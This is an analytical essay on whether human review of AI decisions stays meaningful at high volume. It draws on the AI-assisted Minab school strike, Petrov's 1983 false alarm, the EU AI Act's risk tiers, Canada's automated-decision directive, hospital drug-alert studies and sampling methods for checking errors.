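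The American military uses the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software powered by Palantir. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, and 13,000 within a month.

The first day's rate works out at one target every 86 seconds or less. We can't infer from this how long anyone had for a review, because the military had prepared many targets long before. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, describes years of work on potential Iranian targets and hundreds of sites added in the weeks before the war. Preparing early allows more time for each target, but the information can go out of date before anyone uses it.

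That seems to be what happened in Minab, where a strike hit an elementary school on the first day, February 28, 2026. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that nobody had adequately updated the military's record after the site changed. Within two weeks, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an error on the target list was the probable cause.

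The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report in which three sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were part of the software platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If the sources are right, officials overrode a correct alert, as doctors sometimes do, but with far more at stake.

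As with the hospital overrides, we would need to know how many of these warnings were pointless. If most of the 1,000 targets carried a warning, and nearly all of those sites were unchanged, officials may have learned to disregard them. If only a few targets carried one, ignoring this warning is much harder to excuse. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that targeters commonly relied on outdated imagery, though they should treat an image as only the start of their work. The habit may be older than the software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old data as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

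AI's role in the strike is still unsettled. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the same investigation, in which officials also cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Its headline therefore goes further than the officials did. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

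Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision.

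They are probably right about that, but we can learn little from it about the quality of the check. A person can approve a strike after seeing only an old label on a map, much like a clerk who sees only the data that went into the software. A good check depends on whether the person who approved the site saw the warnings or a recent picture, and had time to act on them.

The Pentagon could answer this question but has not. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither formally released any findings nor directly accepted blame. The findings had reached the military's Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and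 Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress that followed. The findings were still secret in late November.

### Petrov's warning, and rare decisions that went wrong

Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

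The warning was probably false even before Petrov considered any other evidence. If a real attack happened on one night in 10,000 and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000, about ten of every eleven warnings would be false. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night, so the outcome alone doesn't prove that Petrov was careful. His reasons are better evidence. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had thought the chances were about even.

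Lavender's reviewers, by contrast, were checking software that was right nine times in ten by the army's count. Each approval therefore looked reasonable, even though thousands of them together would include hundreds of mistakes.

Rare decisions also go wrong. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the plane was descending toward them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) includes this among five failures of air defense systems in which problems between people and complex machines played a part. Operators of such systems may have almost nothing to do for long periods and then only seconds to authorize a shot.

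| Case | Decisions | Time for each | Evidence besides the system's proposal or warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | One | Minutes | Ground radar, knowledge of the system | Rejected a false warning |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | One | Minutes | The ship's altitude data | Shot down an airliner |
| Lavender, as B. described it | Dozens a day | 20 seconds | None required | Approved the men on the list |
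| Minab, 2026 | Over 1,000 targets struck that day | Unknown | Reported warnings about old data | Struck a school |

The stakes can't explain why Petrov succeeded and the others failed, since lives depended on all of these decisions. The number of decisions may be part of the reason. The best evidence is the change within the Israeli army, which checked names at length when it had a few dozen and hardly at all when it had tens of thousands. But the army also changed whom it would bomb and how many civilian deaths it would accept. B. described commanders shouting for more targets, and said that everyone there had lost people on October 7. The army had so many names because it had decided to pursue junior members.

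The *Vincennes* case suggests that a check can fail even when there are few decisions to review and the right information is on the screen. Like the better reviewers of loans and scans, Petrov had evidence from outside the system, but he was in a bunker and not under fire.

One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that high stakes guarantee a careful check, but four cases can't show how often checks fail. We know about Petrov because the alarm could have led to a nuclear war, and about Minab because so many children died. An officer who quietly refuses a bad target seldom makes the news, and neither does one who approves a good target after a glance. Neither army has published how many proposed targets its reviewers reject, or how many planted errors they catch. Either army could plant errors in an exercise and count how many reviewers catch, without risking anyone's life.

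### The argument that routine practice spreads

Spillover would mean that routine uses make such failures more likely. The argument depends on three premises: one phrase governs both routine and extreme decisions, routine use determines what the phrase means in practice, and the resulting weaker meaning carries over to the extreme cases.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers both routine and extreme cases. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law review article by an American military lawyer, shows that it can describe a driver using adaptive cruise control as easily as a pilot directing armed drones. A 2024 White House framework used it for decisions about launching nuclear weapons. DiNapoli objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement. Weak practices can therefore satisfy it easily, but this also means it had little strictness to lose when applied to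 routine decisions.

Bode gives the best support for the premise about practice. At least 89 states operate air defense systems, and since the 1960s designers have given the operators a smaller and harder role. Bode argues that this history, along with drones that circle before diving on a target and software that proposes targets, has led states to accept a reduced form of human control as "appropriate". This happened without a plan, through decades of separate choices about design and use. Bode infers what states consider acceptable from what they built and used. The evidence covers only weapons, and the lower standard came from militaries' own equipment, not from anything banks or employers did.

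The same process occurs in the weapons debate. Horowitz and Scharre require any definition of meaningful human control to fit the pilot who fires beyond visual range. That is sensible, but it means that existing practice limits how strict the definition can be.

### What American judges feared

The US Supreme Court has made a similar argument about legal tests. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a lawyer claimed free speech protection after Ohio disciplined him for soliciting two eighteen-year-old accident victims, one of them in the hospital. The Court held that commercial speech deserves less protection than other speech, and warned that treating them equally "could invite dilution, simply by a leveling process" of the protection for other speech. If judges had to protect every sales pitch as they protect political speech, they might end up protecting both weakly.

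In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), two men had lost their jobs for using peyote, an illegal drug, in a Native American religious ceremony, and Oregon had refused them unemployment benefits. They asked the Supreme Court to apply its strictest test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, refused to apply that test to ordinary laws that happen to burden religion. He reasoned that so many laws would fail it that judges would be tempted to soften it, and that "watering it down here would subvert its rigor in the other fields". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Oregon should win but thought that the strict test could be applied case by case and that the state had met it.

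Applied to AI, the argument would be that if every loan decision required meaningful human control, officials would come to accept a glance as meaningful control, and would then accept a glance for military strikes too.

The Court did not measure the effect in either case. Later data give a rough idea of it, because Congress restored the strict test for religion in 1993, and it still applies to federal laws. In *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006), the legal scholar Adam Winkler counted federal court decisions that applied strict tests from 1990 to 2003. Courts upheld 59 percent of the challenged laws in religion cases but only 22 percent in free speech cases, so judges could evidently apply the same test leniently in one field and strictly in another. This is evidence against strictness quickly evening out across fields, but it doesn't rule out dilution, because Winkler's count can't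 show how strict the speech cases would otherwise have been.

The legal version is also the most prone to dilution, because the same judges decide both kinds of case and lawyers in one can cite opinions from the other. A loan clerk and an army officer, by contrast, have different training, superiors and laws, and nobody can cite a bank's approval log as a precedent for a military strike. Separate institutions can keep separate standards indefinitely.

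The judges' remedy also has a drawback. The Court denied the strict test to the two men in Oregon in order to protect it. Doing the same with AI would mean giving loan applicants a weaker right to human review in order to protect a standard for weapons. The applicants would lose protection, and nobody has measured the benefit.

### Looking for spillover in weapons policy

Ideas from civilian AI have moved into weapons policy, but in the documented cases they have pushed toward stricter rules. A Human Rights Watch report on the elements of a weapons treaty used a study of 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and civil society as precedent for requiring meaningful human control. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* suggests that armies may be able to learn from civilian debates about AI whose failure can kill. It also says that systems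 may need to inform decisions at "human speed", a protection that B. and his colleagues apparently lacked.

Spillover at the UN talks would look like a delegate arguing that a click of approval is enough for a weapon because it is enough for a loan. The available accounts of the 2026 negotiations include no such argument. Delegates could still have absorbed a weaker idea of control without saying so, but American and Russian opposition to binding rules is enough to explain the weakened text.

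Spillover is more plausible where the civilian and military decisions are alike. The ICRC compares decisions about whom to detain in war, and for how long, with arrest, bail and sentencing decisions, for which police and courts use risk scores. A military detention board could buy a similar tool and copy the Wisconsin court's condition that judges use their own discretion, a civilian standard that Green considers nearly worthless. However, a mistaken detention, unlike a strike, can usually be ended.

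## Do risk-tiered laws prevent the problem?

Risk-tiered laws prevent part of the problem. They group AI uses by possible harm and require human oversight only for the more dangerous groups, which spares people many reviews that would take more effort than they are worth. They do much less to stop oversight from losing its function, because a single high-risk system can make hundreds of thousands of routine decisions a year. When one hospital tried something similar by switching off its less serious warnings about drug interactions, doctors still dismissed 96 percent of the serious ones.

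### The European Union's tiers

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, and a July 2026 amendment extended the bans to software that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Some other systems mainly have to be open about what they are, such as chatbots, which must let users know they are talking to a machine. Most software has almost no duties under the Act. The high-risk tier lies between the bans and these lighter rules and is the only tier that requires human oversight.

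Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, software can enter the high-risk tier if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess before sale. It can also enter if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software used in one of these areas doesn't qualify this way unless the list names its particular use. The employment entry includes software for recruiting and selecting people, and the essential services entry includes software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets public benefits.

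The credit entry covers loans to people but not to companies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude software that assesses companies from the high-risk tier, even if the bank also checks the finances of an owner who backs the loan. The tier can therefore include software that refuses someone a store card but not software that refuses a small company a loan it needs to survive.

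Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build these into the software or leave them to the organisation using it, such as a bank. The Act doesn't specify whether a bank should have a clerk approve every loan or have someone watch the overall results and halt the system if they look wrong.

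The EU AI Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where it requires two people to check each match. Statewatch's *Annex I* reprints the list of high-risk uses, which leaves out software that only checks whether people are who they claim to be, as a passport gate does. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 60 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 36 percent. Real pairs will probably do worse, because both reviewers see the same blurry picture and the same suggested face.

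EU or national law can waive this check for policing, border control, migration and asylum. These are probably the main uses of such software, so the strictest human check in the Act may often be missing where a false match does the most harm.

None of the oversight duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the July amendment postponed that date to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For AI in regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. So nobody can yet observe how banks behave under Article 14, and a judgment of the tier has to rest on its design and on evidence from elsewhere.

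Under the amendment, the high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission may instead set requirements for it under machinery law, the source of the Act's stop button.

### How a system can leave the high-risk tier

A provider may take a system whose use is on the list out of the tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The system may do a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level. It may improve work a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions. It may look for unusual patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions an official will need.

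The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and no authority has to agree beforehand. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities may ask to see the document. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but simplified the information providers must register.

This exemption is only a small loophole for loans and hiring. It is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation, reliability or performance at work. Software that scores loan applicants does that. The law firm William Fry adds that a product with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if credit scoring is one of its functions. The European Commission also doesn't count a specific recommendation about a case as mere preparation. Its help site gives the example of software that recommends jobseekers to employers,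 which can't use the exemption because the recommendations affect who gets referred.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't help the provider either, because the draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, which stays the same whoever approves the output. This improves on Article 22 of the GDPR, which a bank can try to escape by adding a token reviewer. Colorado's test is how much the output influenced the decision, so a company there can still benefit from showing that its reviewer was independent.

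The exemption matters more for software that handles people's files without scoring them. The guidelines suggest that a system could qualify for it if it spots incomplete forms and starts the process of returning them to applicants. If an agency receives 10,000 forms a week and the software wrongly sends back 1 percent, 100 people a week have to apply again, and some will give up. Each mistake is small and procedural, but for someone who gives up the result is the same as a refusal. Article 14 would not require the provider of an exempt system to make the returns easy to oversee.

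The European Commission published these guidelines on May 19, 2026, and they are still a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding law, but regulators will probably start from them.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's rules cover federal departments, so they apply to an official who handles benefits but not to a bank clerk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, sorts systems into four levels and lets the lower two decide without a person:

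| Level | Likely impact | Human role in each decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None required | Nobody |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | None required | Nobody |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Steps in during the process and makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Same as Level III | The Treasury Board |

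The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems even when they only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so departments can't avoid it by adding an official. At every impact level, departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, to set the level. The total is converted into a percentage, and Level III begins at 51 percent, or about 86 points. The questions about impact, which include how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, are worth at most 52 points, and the questions about data are worth up to 55.

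A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would therefore score 31 percent and be placed in Level II, where no person has to look at its decisions. No real system would score that way, since one that can ruin lives will usually get points for its data and design too. But a simple program with severe effects could still get a lower level than a complicated one with milder effects.

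Departments can also lower their risk score by taking precautions. A department that scores at least 80 percent on 41 further questions, about matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and appeals, may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A system with 95 points would fall from 56 percent to 48 percent, which moves it from Level III to Level II. This is reasonable if good data and easy appeals do more for people than an official who approves files. But the department that wants to use the system answers the questions itself, and it can save the cost of human decision-makers if the system scores below Level III.

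Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that bought its software and knows little about how it works could end up in a lower level than one that understands its system well. A rule that gave unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

Departments have to publish their results on the Open Government Portal, but the Secretariat's guide to the tool doesn't give the number of systems at each level. Such a count would show how often the requirement for a human decision applies, but not whether the levels are right. If most systems were in Levels I and II, departments might be automating mainly minor decisions, or they might be scoring their systems too low. Someone would have to rescore a sample independently to find out.

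At Levels III and IV, the directive requires a human to make the final decision but doesn't limit how many such decisions an official may make in a day. At Level IV, departments must be able to verify that staff completed their training, which is easier to record than whether staff catch errors. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also log complaints and human overrides and use them to find problems. Departments would learn little about missed errors from overrides alone, but they might learn more from complaints, since people complain about decisions that officials wrongly let through.

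### What happened when hospitals sorted their warnings

*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes sorting drug warnings by severity as one of the most important ways to stop doctors from overriding them, although it found no agreement on how many severity levels to use. Hospitals have tested this approach, which resembles risk tiers.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same drug-interaction database. One displayed its warnings differently according to severity, and its doctors accepted 100 percent of the most severe ones. The other did not sort its warnings, and its doctors accepted only 34 percent of the most severe ones. Alshehri and Alanazi (2023) cite this result in their survey of pharmacists, *Pharmacists'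 Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, as a reason for hospitals to consider tiers.

They don't mention that doctors at the sorted hospital had no choice about the most severe warnings. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009), these were "hard stops", which prevented the doctor from going ahead with the order. A conference slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the 100 percent in the same way. Even a tired or inattentive doctor would have accepted every one of these warnings, so the figure doesn't show whether tiers make people more careful.

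Blocking the order may still have been the right design. The hard stops made up only 0.2 percent of warnings, and if experts agree that nobody should ever combine two drugs, there is little reason to ask a doctor each time. Such a block is closer to the AI Act's bans than to its high-risk tier. A bank can't treat its software's refusals the same way, because some are wrong and nobody knows in advance which.

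The result for the next level of severity is more useful because doctors could override those warnings. They accepted 29 percent at the hospital that sorted its warnings and about 10 percent at the other. The reason is unclear, partly because the accounts conflict. Patient Safety Solutions writes that the unsorted warnings did not interrupt doctors at all. If so, the study compared interruptions with notices that doctors could ignore. According to the slide, the hospital with sorted warnings likely did better because it interrupted doctors less than the other did, which reduced alert fatigue. Only the slide's account would support tiers as a remedy for fatigue.

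Labeling a warning as severe does little if the warning is usually wrong. At the Leuven hospital that Van De Sijpe and colleagues studied, doctors overrode most of the "very severe" warnings, usually with good reason. Patient Safety Solutions summarizes a study by Isaac and colleagues in which doctors outside hospitals were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity warnings than lesser ones. But in another outpatient study, by Shah and colleagues, doctors accepted 67 percent of the warnings in the top two levels. That system's list of interactions was probably better focused on real clinical problems, so the quality of the list may matter more than the number of levels.

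A change at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, provides a cleaner test of whether removing lesser warnings helps people notice the rest. In January 2014 the hospital stopped showing warnings about drug interactions of "intermediate" severity and kept the "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one warning, so they could tell which warning a doctor was responding to. Doctors accepted a warning by erasing the order.

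| Type of warning | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The hospital had hoped doctors would also pay more attention to the other kinds of warning, but they accepted the same share of warnings about duplicate orders and a slightly smaller share of those about allergies. A fourth type, for past adverse reactions, was too rare to show a clear change.

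Even the rise from 2.1 to 3.9 percent may not mean that doctors became more attentive. Suppose they had accepted 175 of about 4,461 severe interaction warnings before the change, as they did after it. The other 223 acceptances in the earlier period would then have come from about 14,756 intermediate warnings, a rate of 1.5 percent. Removing those warnings would raise the overall acceptance rate to 3.9 percent without anyone behaving differently. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they could have compared only the severe warnings.

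Doctors also erased fewer orders after the change, 175 instead of 398. If some of the 223 erasures that no longer happened would have been sensible corrections, patients went without them. The study didn't measure harm to patients, and it couldn't show whether doctors placed erased orders again.

Bayview did leave many pointless warnings in place. Its software warned about a duplicate whenever a doctor reordered a drug that the patient had received in the past 24 hours, even for drugs that doctors commonly order more than once a day. After the change, these made up 77 percent of the single warnings. All the warnings on an order appeared in one window, in the same font and color, so the important ones didn't stand out. A hospital that had removed most of its pointless warnings might have seen a larger effect, but some other hospitals that reduced their warnings found no change in the share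 that doctors accepted.

These results are evidence against the idea that sparing people minor reviews will make them better at major ones. Similarly, in Yan's experiment with AI assistants, people who had fewer requests to judge were no better at refusing the bad ones. Neither study followed people for years, so a slow improvement remains possible.

### Half a million decisions in one tier

Legal tiers are even less likely than the hospitals' tiers to reduce a reviewer's workload. Hospitals sorted individual warnings, so a doctor saw fewer of them. The AI Act sorts software once, before it goes on sale, so every loan application that a bank's software scores falls in the same tier. A clerk who reviews 400 files a week would still have 400 if the Act had ten tiers.

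The loan desk that makes 10,000 decisions a week would make about 520,000 high-risk decisions a year, and five reviewers would still have 72 seconds for each. Canada's tool takes volume into account only through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's suggestion that departments might update their assessment more often if a system handles many cases.

The only estimate of the size of the EU's high-risk tier hides this because it counts systems rather than decisions. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, according to Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), which traces the figure to a 2021 Commission document. The bank's software counts as one system whether it scores 50 applicants a year or half a million, so a small share of systems could easily make most of the decisions that affect people's lives.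 An estimate of how many decisions fall in the tier would be much more useful for planning how many reviewers Europe needs.

The tiers also don't depend on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a review costs €4 and catches half the errors. If the software errs in 10 percent of cases, reviewing every case is worthwhile when the average error does at least €80 of harm. If it errs in 0.1 percent, the average error has to do at least €8,000 of harm. Two credit systems with these error rates belong to the same tier. A legislator could hardly avoid this, because the provider has to classify its system before any bank has used it. But a regulator could let the amount of review depend on the error rate that a bank later measures, and the word "commensurate" in Article 14 might be broad enough to allow that.

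The two systems differ most on reversibility. Canada defines its levels partly by whether officials can undo a decision. The EU's list of essential services includes both credit scoring and ambulance dispatch software. An applicant wrongly refused a loan can reapply, but a patient whose ambulance goes to someone else may die. The Act requires the Commission to consider reversibility and the number of people affected before adding a use to the list, but both of these uses were on the original list and carry the same duties.

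This grouping could also allow spillover. If regulators accept a quick click of approval as effective oversight of loans, companies that make dispatch software could argue that the same words require no more of them. Regulators can answer that "commensurate" means different things for a loan and an ambulance. No one has made this argument yet. Canada's approach carries less of this risk because officials at the lower levels don't review individual decisions, so they have no routine approvals to get used to.

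### The case for tiers

Defenders of tiers have good answers to some of these criticisms. A category based on purpose is easy to predict. A company developing software to rank job applicants knows from the start that it must meet the high-risk rules, and the classification is the same in every EU country. If the tier depended on volume, a bank could change category by growing, or split its lending among several subsidiaries to stay small. The European Commission also assesses split systems as a whole, so a provider can't divide one credit system into harmless-looking parts to avoid the high-risk tier.

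Human oversight is only one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must also manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and document how the system works. These duties could prevent some errors before a clerk reviews the decisions. Suppose they cut the share of wrong loan decisions from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but errors then become so rare that the clerk catches only a fifth of them instead of half. Out of 10,000 decisions, 40 errors would get past the clerk instead of 100. Applicants would be much better off, even though the clerk would catch only 10 errors instead of 100.

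This argument supports the Act as a whole more than it supports Article 14. It depends on the other requirements working, and they don't apply to banks yet either. If they work, the case for having a clerk review every file weakens, because each review prevents less harm.

Tiers are also a sensible response to excess cost. According to the Commission's guidelines, a short list of uses avoids unnecessary burdens on most systems, and the exemption for procedural tasks removes more. Canada goes further by letting software make minor decisions alone. If a wrong decision can be undone quickly and people can appeal, paying an official to confirm each one would probably achieve very little. If the official would have too little time to check anything, leaving her out is also more honest, because nobody can mistake the software's decision for hers.

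The defense works less well for decisions that are both serious and frequent, such as those in lending, hiring and benefits. Canada would require a human to make the decision if such a system reached Level III, but the number of cases would then determine how much judgment that person could apply to each one. The EU gives banks more freedom to choose another form of oversight, but a bank that wants to look careful may well have a clerk approve every file.

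### Can a law require people to notice their own bias?

The AI Act does try to deal with reviewers who trust software too much. Article 14 includes a duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think the provision will be hard to make work.

The duty falls on the software provider, but much of the cause lies with the bank. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls the clerk's workload, her training, and whether anyone holds her responsible for the result. Article 26, which sets the bank's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could reasonably read the two articles together, so that the bank would share the duty for the causes it controls.

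The word "aware" is also a problem, because a provider might meet the requirement with a paragraph in the manual. A clerk who has read it will still have six minutes for each file. Some of the best remedies, such as a lower caseload, don't make anyone more aware. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing shouldn't count. That reading is plausible, but until a court adopts it, a provider has little reason to do more than the minimum.

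Proving a violation would be difficult too. One bad approval doesn't show that the clerk was biased, since careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting a bank's review process as an experiment would usually cost too much, and that courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review. An expert might find from time stamps, for example, that the clerk spent eight seconds on each file. Testing reviewers with planted errors would be cheaper, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it.

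People also often disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 percent of men's. Suppose it picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the software fails its provider's test. A recruiter might still consider the choice fair, since with groups this small, picking one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context. If the recruiter accepts the software's list, it isn't clear whether she has missed an error or made a reasonable judgment.

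The focus on automation bias may also lead providers who fear fines for overtrusted software to add so many expressions of doubt that reviewers reject good recommendations. Those mistakes would hurt both the bank and the applicants. This is plausible because the professionals in the Commission's own hiring and lending experiment already ignored most of the AI's advice and earned less as a result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human errors to errors that shift power to machines, though the Act doesn't explain the choice.

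The exemption from the high-risk tier makes the problem harder to see. A system can qualify if it compares finished decisions with earlier ones and isn't meant to change a decision "without proper human review". Suppose a benefits agency's tool flags an approval as unusual. The official may reverse the approval just because of the flag, in which case the tool has in effect made the decision. But once a provider classifies its tool as exempt, the Article 14 duty concerning automation bias no longer applies. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to address automation bias in the self-assessment they use to claim the exemption.

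The European Commission's later draft guidelines partly address this. They define "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive, require the tool to flag the discrepancy and give information about it, and forbid it to propose a new outcome. An official who can see the original evidence is better placed than one who sees only a score. But the provider makes this assessment before the tool is in use, when it can't know whether the agency will give officials time to read the evidence.

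Meeting the Act's oversight rules also doesn't settle whether a lending decision counts as automated under the GDPR. After the SCHUFA ruling, that depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score. A bank could assign trained clerks, warn them about automation bias and give them the power to overrule the software, and a court could still find that its decisions were automated.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will fill in the Act's details to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, and to bind banks as well as providers. The most thorough approach would be to test each oversight arrangement for bias, but they doubt that legislators will demand anything so expensive, and suggest a checklist of known causes and remedies as an alternative. A checklist that included the number of files each reviewer handles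 would at least bring workload into the law.

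## What oversight still works at high volume?

Oversight can still work at high volume if people don't try to approve every decision. Reviewers can study a small number of well-chosen cases, measure how often the software is wrong, and reconsider a decision when someone complains. None of these methods corrects every error, but an organization that combines them can find out how many errors it is missing.

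### Checking fewer cases properly

The loan desk makes 10,000 decisions a week, 100 of them wrong. If its five reviewers look at every file, they have 72 seconds for each and catch perhaps 10 errors. They could instead spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 files and let the other 9,000 decisions go out unreviewed. Suppose the bank picks files that are likely to contain mistakes, and those 1,000 contain 60 of the 100 errors. If a 12-minute review catches 60 percent of the errors in these files, the reviewers correct 36, more than three times as many as before.

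The gain depends on choosing files that are more likely to contain errors. At the same catch rate, the 1,000 files must contain at least 17 errors for reviewers to catch more than they would by skimming. A random 1,000 would contain about ten, and the reviewers would catch six of them.

With a good selection, 6 percent of the chosen files also contain an error, instead of 1 percent, which should help because people miss a larger share of rare targets. Most of the benefit probably comes from the extra minutes, though, since a shorter list alone didn't make the doctors at Bayview more careful.

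One way to select decisions for human review is by the software's confidence in them. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes systems in which a person steps in when an output has a low confidence score. This works for cases where the software is uncertain, but not for errors it makes with high confidence. If it has counted a stranger's debts as the applicant's, the applicant will appear heavily indebted and the software will refuse the application with a high confidence score. A rule that flags files where debts appeared suddenly might catch that error, but the bank can write such rules only for mistakes it already knows about.

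American health insurers choose which treatments to review on a large scale. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that covered 33 million people in the federal Medicare program in 2024, require doctors to get approval before many expensive treatments. Some insurers exempt doctors who have a record of following their rules, an arrangement called a gold card. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, UnitedHealth launched a national gold card program and cut the number of services that need approval. UnitedHealth handled 1.0 request per member in 2024 and denied 12.8 percent of them, while Elevance handled 3.0 per member and denied 4.2 percent. Both denied about 13 requests for every 100 members.

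That would be expected if UnitedHealth had mostly stopped reviewing requests it would have approved anyway. But the two insurers' members and rules may differ, and the figures don't show whether the denials were right. Centene doesn't fit the pattern, since it handled 2.9 requests per member and still denied 12.3 percent. Gold cards, like any selective review, can also miss problems in the cases they skip. A doctor who has earned an exemption might start ordering unnecessary treatments, and the insurer wouldn't notice unless it kept checking a random sample of that doctor's requests.

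### Random samples and planted errors

A random sample of decisions can be used to estimate the errors missed when reviewers check only selected cases. Suppose a bank's reviewers carefully check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If 1 percent of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives roughly this upper limit.

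The sample doesn't need to be larger for ten million decisions than for 10,000, so the method is well suited to high volume. Reviewing the sample's 300 files takes 60 hours at 12 minutes each.

At the loan desk, where 1 percent of decisions are wrong, the sample would typically contain about three errors. This gives only a rough estimate, since three errors are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 percent. Correcting them helps only three applicants, but the errors may share a cause. If all three came from a credit bureau that had mixed up two people's records, the bank could search its other files for the same mistake.

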